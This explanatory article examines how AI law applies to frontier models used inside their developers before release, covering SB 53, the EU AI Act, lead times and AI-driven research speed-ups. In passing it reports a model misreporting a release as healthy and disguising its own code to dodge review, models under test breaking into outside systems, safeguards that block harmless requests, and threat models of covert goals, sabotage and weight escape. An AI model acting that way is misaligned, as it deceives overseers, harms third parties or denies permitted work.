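# AI regulation and privately developed frontier models

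## Private frontier development and the argument about its regulation

Companies that build general-purpose AI models usually train them, test them and use them in their own coding and research before giving customers access. Legislators have written most AI rules for the period after customers get access. Lawyers, safety researchers and the industry disagree about whether those rules also cover the earlier period, or companies that never sell a model, and as of late 2026 the answer differs by jurisdiction.

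### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because the models that fit this description change every few months, lawmakers usually set a threshold based on training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

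Training has two broad stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as feeding a model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specification. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters, to make a usable system, as with the model GPT-5 and the system ChatGPT. These stages overlap, so a model can do useful work for its developer while it is still in training.

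Such work is called internal deployment. The usual definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Under this definition, a company deploys a system internally when it makes the system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". US statutes use the term "internal use" for much the same thing. Some later writers find "exclusively" too narrow. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that a laboratory uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that the narrower definition leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also on sale. The narrower definition is more convenient for discussing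 whether the law applies to a model before its release. The wider one also covers internal use after release, when the version staff use may have fewer restrictions than the one customers get.

Stix and colleagues describe internal deployment by three features. The first is the state of the system, which may have had less testing than a public product, may lack its safeguards, and may have permission to read, write or run things that customers' copies cannot, including the code that trains its successors. The second is who has access, which can be the whole staff, a small team, or other AI systems. The third is what the company uses the system for, above all automating AI research. Much of this was guesswork in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence about what permissions internal systems had. A little more is public now. *Risk Reporting for Developers'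 Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's published account of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company disclosed that it kept "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards and used one in a virology trial.

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer, though not necessarily to everyone. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan at that time to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Such restricted access lies between internal deployment and a public launch. Outside partners can use the model, but the public cannot examine it, and a law written only in terms of "deployment" or "the market" may or may not cover this kind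 of access.

### Why companies use their models first

Testing is the most defensible reason for developers to keep a finished model private before release. They need time to learn what it can do and to add safeguards, and people who worry about internal deployment don't want them to skip this work.

Companies also have reason to use their models internally, since a coding assistant that customers would pay for is useful to its developer too. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of "Gemini for Google", an internal-only assistant trained on Google's proprietary data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive put the AI-written share of the company's code at about 90%. Models also help to build their successors. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used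 its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos was in wide internal use late in its own development. Stix and colleagues consider this help with AI research the strongest economic motive for internal use, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies have.

A company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell that advantage to its rivals, and Stix and colleagues expect some developers to limit releases for this reason. However, companies also have strong incentives to release models, because they need revenue to pay for training and they compete on launches.

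### Triggers, and why product law waits for the market

A trigger is the event that starts a legal duty. In product law, the trigger is usually market entry, for sensible reasons. Selling a product exposes the public to risks that were mostly limited to the people developing it. The design has also settled by then, so inspectors can test a single fixed version. And because sales are hard to hide, regulators don't have to search for products to inspect.

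Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation inherited these assumptions, and that they suit a product better than a model used inside the company developing it. Such a model may be in use while it is still being developed. Staff can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems, and there is no launch date at which an assessor might step in.

Many other triggers are possible, and one statute can use several. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun a large enough training run, but it owes a public transparency report only when it deploys a model. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the company instead of the model, with duties that might begin at a certain level of yearly spending on AI research or compute, largely regardless of whether the company releases a model.

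Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a summary of the longer report, notes that in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation, the rules on handling dangerous products apply before market release or regardless of it. AI Frontiers points out that a laboratory working with dangerous pathogens gets no exemption for having nothing to sell. The strength of this comparison depends on whether an unreleased model is more like a pathogen or a prototype car. The danger from a pathogen is physical and well documented, whereas the danger from internal models was neither for most of the period in which these works were written.

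### The argument in four premises

The case that current regulation misses private development runs roughly like this:

1. Developers use their most capable models before release, and may never release some of them.
2. Such use can cause serious harm.
3. Legal duties mostly begin at release.
4. Regulators cannot see what a developer has not released.

Versions of the argument that current regulation cannot govern frontier development were circulating by 2025, and the Mythos model gave them a concrete example. After Mythos appeared, Just Security described a "dangerous governance gap" in the United States: a White House policy framework discourages Congress from overseeing frontier development and seeks to displace state laws, while Congress's own bills have stalled.

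The conclusion claims more than the premises support, because "mostly" allows exceptions. But each of the two legal premises supports it independently. Even a regulator who could see everything could only observe if the company had no legal duty to enforce, and compliance with a duty that nobody can check depends on the company's good faith. Anyone who accepts that internal use is common and dangerous therefore has to rebut both legal premises to reject the conclusion.

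Few dispute that developers use models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues say this internal-only period has since become shorter, though its exact length is often unknown for recent models. The next section, "How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones", covers the open questions of how far ahead private models are and whether companies will never release their best ones.

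Harm is harder to establish. Delaney and colleagues argue that a model could act against its developer's wishes, or that an employee with access could misuse or steal it. They fear this could lead to sabotage of AI research, direct misuse for weapons or large cyberattacks, and the escape of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Stix and colleagues focus on loss of control over a model that covertly pursues its own goals, and on a company that gathers economic and political power unobserved. These are mostly scenarios, and the closest thing to a test is the set of incidents described in "The EU research exemption and the 2026 testing incidents".

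The claim that duties mostly begin at release looks the weakest of the four. Stix and colleagues themselves reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could often be read more broadly than public or commercial release. SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months. Apollo Research finds several ways the EU's AI Act could cover internal deployment, but calls the question open. Most of the following sections test this claim by going through the law of the EU, the US states, the federal government and other countries, then general law, coverage thresholds and licensing.

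The argument is stronger on visibility. Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders can learn about a public model from user complaints, independent research and press coverage, but have no such evidence about an internal one unless the company chooses to disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that outsiders know especially little about systems used only within AI companies. "Cannot see" is still too strong. Charnock and colleagues mention that a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities, though he did so by arrangement with the company. "How a regulator can learn what an unreleased model does" covers what an authority could find out without such an invitation, along with the three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify in current rules. "What current regulation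 can and cannot govern" considers whether the argument's conclusion holds.

### The case against regulating development

One can accept all four premises and still think that the law should not regulate development. The venture capital firm a16z, which has money in AI companies, compares models to hammers, since the law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making one. It argues that rules on development burden small developers most and do not change whether a criminal who uses AI for fraud is liable. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on the design, development and training of models, so that developers do not face different rules in different states. When SB 53 was still a bill, an analyst for a technology trade group complained that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork,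 not tangible harm". Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports this remark alongside Anthropic's opposite view, that the bill would merely formalise what leading companies already did.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before deployment can cover every tool a system will use or every setting it will encounter, since some do not exist yet. It favors continuous evaluation in real use instead.

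These objections apply to some rules more than others. The *Fortune* commentary is a much stronger argument against one-time certification than against supervising a model that its developer already uses internally, since internal use is a kind of real use. The hammer comparison depends on the maker and the user being different people. In internal deployment they are the same company, so a rule on use would apply to the developer anyway. The concern about small firms applies more to a rule based only on a compute threshold than to SB 53's heavier duties, which cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The concern about hindering research still applies. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight, acknowledge that a badly drawn line between research and operational use could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments.

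### Four test cases

Legal terms such as "deploy" or "placing on the market" are easier to assess when applied to specific cases, and four cases account for most of the difficulties.

A developer's staff may use an unreleased model to build its successor. No one outside the company uses the model, but the code and training data it produces may end up in a product that millions use. A law that applies only from release would cover the successor but might not cover the model that helped build it.

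In case B, a model under test breaks into another organisation's computers, harming someone outside the company before any release. Such incidents occurred in 2026, including the RubyGems incident in May and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses these incidents because it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report them.

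Case C is a model that only vetted partners may use, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went first to "trusted partners" at the US government's request so that its capabilities could be assessed, and reached the public on 9 July. Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Access that lets a partner find vulnerabilities in its own software would seem to fall outside that exception, but a preview that serves both purposes is harder to classify.

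Case D is a developer that trains frontier models and sells nothing. The closest real company is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two others in June 2024. The forecasting firm FutureSearch reports in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* that the company has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people. As of 26 November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has trained a model above California's compute threshold. If it has, it is a frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to report on internal use applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which a company without sales is unlikely to have.

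## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

The claim that developers use their most capable models before release needs different evidence from the claim that they may never release some of them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, also separates temporary from permanent internal use. Temporary internal use is fairly easy to document because companies often mention it once they release the model. Companies have little reason to describe a model they never release.

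### Lead times

Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and risks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives 24 February 2026 as the day staff first got an early version. The company was worried by signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, so it first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal infrastructure. This was Anthropic's first such review. It announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after the internal launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the gap as "at least six weeks", which is safer wording because the review came before *widespread* internal use, and a few people must have worked with the model earlier to carry it out.

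Most other cases have no dates. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deploying it, and that staff used snapshots of Opus 4.6 (copies saved during training) more widely as training neared its end. He also cites OpenAI's mention of using a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5 internally. The only evidence for Google is a general remark by AI Frontiers in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release.

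The two newest entries in the table come from Anthropic's announcements *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

| Model | Internal use before release | Release | Known lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Available inside OpenAI | Public, 2023 | About six months | Pistillo |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Snapshots used in late training | Public, 2026 | Undated | Pistillo |
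| Claude Opus 4.7 | "Substantial" use | Public, 2026 | Undated | Pistillo |
| GPT-5.5 | Pre-final version used | Public, 2026 | Undated | Pistillo |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Vetted partners only, 7 April 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tests before deployment | Public (Fable) and vetted partners (Mythos), 9 June 2026 | Undated | Anthropic |
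| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | "Prerelease testing" on real projects | Public (Fable) and vetted organisations (Mythos), 9 November 2026 | Undated | Anthropic |

AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen. The drop from six months to six weeks compares only two models, from different companies and three years apart, so I would not call it a narrowing trend.

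The table also omits models that were never released, so it cannot show how common they are. It measures each lead from first internal use, not from the end of training. Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview in February, while most of the tests in the system card used the final snapshot. Some of the six weeks therefore went into finishing the model, and the finished version was private for less time. That shorter period is the relevant one for suspicions that companies are hoarding models. The full six weeks matter for the risk that a half-tested model does damage inside the company, since an unfinished model with access to the company's code can already do harm.

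### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and limited them to using it for cybersecurity work. In testing, the model had found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic judged that wide access could speed up attacks as well as defence. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general sale.

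Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that no developer had initially withheld a model from the public altogether since OpenAI did so with GPT-2. He considers the two cases very different because OpenAI was cautious about effects it could not predict, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger.

The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. On 9 June Anthropic launched a newer model in two forms with identical weights. It released Fable 5 to everyone and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

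The restrictions on Fable 5 leave part of the gap open. Classifiers, smaller programs that detect certain topics, pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, because of these handoffs, Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

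Another of these classifiers screens for work that would speed up frontier AI development, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it does not want to help other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. With the classifier in place, customers who buy the model get an older one for some of the work that makes the new model most valuable to Anthropic. According to the same system card, Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 to investigate a method of steering models and to strengthen a testing pipeline.

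A released model can also become unavailable. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, written by a software vendor, reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive, and that Anthropic was working to restore it. By 1 September Anthropic was releasing the next version, again in a general and a vetted form.

### Results from models before their release

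Companies sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done, which gives outsiders a rough idea of the gap in ability. In the summer of 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers noted that the public would not get this model for months, although OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August. OpenAI's best public model was therefore weaker than its unreleased one, at least in competition mathematics.

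On 9 November 2026, Anthropic credited Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with several results from before their release. It said the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line. It also credited them with three working electronic devices designed from scratch and with software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have carried out.

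Version 5.1, the immediate predecessor, was already public during the last ten weeks before that announcement, so these results do not suggest a private model several generations ahead. They also do not show that 5.1 would have failed at the same tasks, because they cover only one model. They do show that companies use private models for real work. A company that uses a model to migrate its software is relying on that model, even if it calls this testing. Some of the legal exemptions in later sections depend on what counts as testing or research.

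### How much AI research the models do

A short lead matters more if the developer uses the unreleased model to build its successor. Anthropic wrote in a risk update on Mythos Preview that it used the model heavily for coding, data generation and other multi-step tasks. Some people want regulators to approve a model before it is used for such work (see "Licensing and approval before training, internal use or release"). Most of the published evidence on how much companies use models this way concerns Anthropic, so it may not hold for other companies.

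Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also gives figures on the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Campbell's (2026) Engadget article, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, I think rightly, because Anthropic's own models judged whether Claude had led a piece of work or followed a person's instructions. They may overrate Claude's role, or miss a decision that a researcher made in conversation and never wrote down. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February than the level itself, provided that Anthropic kept the same raters and rules throughout. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and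 monitor such figures.

The share of code a model writes is easier to measure but less informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a June 2026 figure that is lower than the 90% the company's chief executive had given by January. Claude's coding presumably hadn't gotten worse, so the two figures probably measure different things. The article also describes an experiment closer to research, in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

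More code does not mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported a roughly eightfold rise in code for the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that research had sped up by much less. Suppose that researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and that every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if code then took no time at all, the other half would remain, and output could at most double:

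$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

Here *c* is the share of time that coding used to take and *k* is how many times faster coding has become. With *c* at one half and *k* at eight, the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times. If the company produces eight times as much code, much of the extra code must be for things that were not worth coding before, such as trying out more ideas. Kwa says the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

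Staff surveys about how much faster people work are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and question wording, and cited its own earlier research showing that people are bad at judging such speedups.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth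 in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

The estimate is highly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It is also weak evidence about messier work without clear answers. METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Still, if the central estimate is right, a six-week lead now contains as much progress on tasks with clear answers as a twelve-week lead did before the acceleration.

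Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but readers could not have told from it how close that estimate was to two.

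This closeness matters because research acceleration has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model did not trigger the policy's category for automated research.

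Anthropic also has evidence for its position. It judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers. The model's system card describes it reporting a software release as healthy without checking properly, and trying to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. In the system card for version 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic again placed the model well below human researchers. (The same card raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of the incidents described in "The EU research exemption and the 2026 testing incidents".) These judgments do not contradict METR's estimate, because a model can be a poor substitute for a researcher and still make a team of researchers much faster.

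### Private for a time, or for good

Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in 2026 suggest that they need customers and don't want to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic released general-access Fable models in June, September and November, twelve and then ten weeks apart. Between the first and the third, it cut the price of a million input tokens, the word fragments that models process, from $10 to $8. It tuned Fable 5's safeguards to block some harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners first but was selling it publicly by 9 July.

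Frequent releases do not close the gap, though. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it told customers to expect more capable models in the coming months, and companies begin developing the next model before they launch the current one. Each model may be private only briefly, but the company almost always has a better one internally. The evidence best supports this version of the claim, which is enough for the premise. A law that applies to models only from release would eventually cover nearly every model in the table, but only after the company had used the model.

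The evidence on whether companies keep models private permanently is mixed and depends on what counts as a model. Companies keep particular versions to themselves, such as Google's assistant trained on proprietary data. A company can also sell a model but withhold some of its uses, as with Fable 5. I know of no documented case in which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google finished its most capable general-purpose model and then decided never to release either it or a successor of the same class. That is weak evidence that no such case exists, because outsiders would have trouble finding one. Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, may turn out to be the exception.

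The commercial reasons for releasing models could also change. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of a doubling in pace, companies have a stronger motive than in 2025 to keep such a model from rivals. Yet Anthropic kept selling its models throughout the period METR studied. Legislators can therefore reasonably plan for permanent secrecy, but the case for regulating internal use does not depend on it.

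## When EU duties begin

The EU's AI Act grew out of product-safety law, so most of its duties begin only when a product reaches the European market. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Whether those rules apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use depends on two phrases in the articles and one paragraph of the preamble. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

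### Systems and models

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, decisions or other output. It distinguishes the system from any general-purpose model inside it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains the model GPT-5, and a coding agent that works in a company's repository is also a system containing a general-purpose model.

Duties for systems depend on what people use them for. The Act bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" ones such as border control, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It sets no specific obligations for other systems, according to the FAQ of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that these would make up 85% of all systems. They would usually include an internal tool that writes code or runs experiments. The tool's developer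 would still have a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened it to a duty to take measures to support that knowledge.

A provider's duties depend on how powerful its model is. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a "model with systemic risk", the most capable class, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For frontier developers, whether the Act covers the model therefore matters much more than whether it covers the surrounding system.

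### What Article 2(1) covers

Three clauses of Article 2(1) matter for internal deployment:

- Clause (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, who place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, or who place general-purpose models on the market there.
- Clause (b) covers deployers, meaning organisations or people who use an AI system professionally, if they are established or located in the Union.
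- Clause (c) covers providers and deployers based elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the Union.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 3's definitions of the key terms as they stood on 27 July 2026. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the Union market for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

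The words "own use" are the clearest basis for covering internal deployment. A developer that gives its staff a new coding agent is supplying a system for its own use, and the definition does not require a customer. But clause (a) mentions putting into service only for systems. For models it mentions only placing on the market, although the legislators had the other phrase in the same sentence and could have used it again. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, accordingly concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. It also relies on Article 3(63), which leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose model. (The research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are a separate obstacle, which the next section takes up.)

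### Recital 97 and models built into internal systems

The best reason to doubt IAPP's conclusion is recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* contains these steps, in this order:

1. Model duties apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.
2. If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
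3. Model duties do not apply when the provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
4. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
5. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses, before market placement, only for research, development and prototyping.

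Pistillo builds his strongest argument on the integration rule. A developer can do little with a model until it builds the model into a system, because work such as automating research requires access to code, computing power and tools. When staff start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use, and the recital then treats the model inside as placed on the market. Developers nearly always build a model into a system before releasing it, so if Pistillo is right, the Act covers most internally deployed frontier models before launch, at least when they are used in the Union.

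The internal-process exception is the best reply to Pistillo, who mentions it only in a footnote. The legislators evidently accepted that a company could build its own model into its own system, use it in-house and have no duties for the model. The European Commission states the converse, that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" it is essential for a product or service offered to third parties on the Union market, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. The words "at least" leave the Commission room to count other internal uses too.

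It is unclear whether a model that helps build its successor is essential for providing a service. On a narrow reading, "essential" covers only a model the service needs in order to run, such as one that filters messages in a chat product, and not a model that wrote some of the product's code months earlier. On a wider reading, it also covers a model without which the company could not develop its products at anything like the same pace. Even then, the exception would still apply to uses such as payroll or travel bookings. The wider reading becomes easier to defend as companies such as Anthropic report relying more heavily on their models. The narrow reading seems closer to the words "for providing", but a court could choose either.

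The recital's statement that systemic-risk models are "always" subject to the "relevant obligations" might make this argument unnecessary. It comes directly after the exception, and the recital justifies it by the serious harm such models could do, which suggests that the legislators did not want frontier developers to use the exception at all. However, "relevant obligations" may mean only those that already apply under the articles. The recital's next sentence also excludes models in research and development.

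A recital also cannot override an article. Pistillo cites a line of Court judgments for this when he rejects a generous reading of another recital on research. The same rule counts against his own use of recital 97, because Article 3(9) requires a model to become available on the Union market and does not mention integration. He can answer that recital 97 only explains what "making available" means, and he cites a 1989 judgment that a recital may "cast light on" a rule. That answer is plausible for an internal system used in a business, but it depends on reading "market" very broadly.

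Pistillo's other argument about models relies directly on that word. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. Supplying a model to one's own staff for work might therefore count as placing it on the market, even without recital 97. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of market placement. But the Commission's summary of the guidelines limits this example to processes that are essential for third parties or affect people's rights. The argument also leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, as Pistillo concedes. He rightly finds the integration argument more persuasive.

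He also argues that if internal models were exempt, the Act would cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This would be odd, but it matters less than it appears, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on most in-house systems of either kind.

### Use in California

The words "in the Union" are a bigger obstacle than "market" to applying EU duties to a Californian developer. Under clause (a), the supply or the market has to be in the Union, and Pistillo says it is still unclear how courts and regulators will interpret this. His example is a developer that opens an internal system to staff in its EU offices. If engineers in Dublin use the same agent as their colleagues in San Francisco, there is a good case that the developer has supplied it for its own use in the Union. But a developer could avoid Pistillo's strongest argument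 by denying the Dublin office access until launch, because it would then be hard to find any use in the Union.

Clauses (b) and (c) appear to offer a way around this. Pistillo suggests that a foreign company's European staff could be deployers under clause (b). But a deployer uses a system "under its authority", and employees normally work under their employer's authority. The company is therefore the more natural deployer, and it is unclear whether a branch office makes it "located" in the Union.

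Clause (c) applies even if the system never leaves California. In Pistillo's example, a developer runs a research agent in the United States and sends the results to staff in Europe, who use them. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, calls this clause difficult. The clause was meant partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results, but its wording is far broader. Under Commission guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use further downstream should not trigger duties by itself. A company that deliberately sends research results to its own European office could hardly rely on that guidance. It is less clear whether the clause applies when a model writes software in California that the company later sells in Europe.

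Even if Pistillo is right about both clauses, they concern AI systems, not models. The European Commission notes that the Act's rules for models regulate only the "provider", which it describes as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A research agent could therefore fall under clause (c) without its developer having any of the systemic-risk duties.

### Duties for a model on its way to the market

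A developer that intends to sell its model in Europe has duties well before launch. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. If the provider does not notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model, it may still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

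The second half of the deadline makes notice due earlier. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The model passes 10^25 operations on day 10. If the two weeks started then, notice would be due by day 24. But the developer knew the size of the run before it started, so notice is due by day 14 at the latest. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before a large pre-training run begins.

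The Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. Read literally, this means that a model nobody has marketed has no provider who could notify, which would make early notification pointless. The European Commission avoids this problem by asking for notice of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". This is sensible, but it makes the duty depend on the developer's intentions, and a company may not have decided whether to launch in Europe.

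It is less clear when the other duties begin. The European Commission says the systemic-risk obligations apply from the moment a model has the relevant capabilities, which the Act presumes once training passes the compute threshold. Under recital 97, however, model duties apply once the model is on the market. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission had promised that the AI Office, its AI supervisor, would clarify which duties apply during development. The final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

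The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) define where one model ends and another begins. As the Commission's Service Desk FAQ explains, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Everything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name.

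If a developer sells one version of a model in Europe and uses a better version from the same pre-training run internally, the internal version is legally part of a model already on the market, so the provider cannot argue that its duties have not yet begun. Only a new pre-training run raises the harder questions about recital 97. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an internal model comes from a new run, and the Commission says that determining this may require technical details that companies do not publish.

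The same rule can also postpone duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a new release may still qualify for the later deadline if it derives from an old enough training run.

### The Code of Practice

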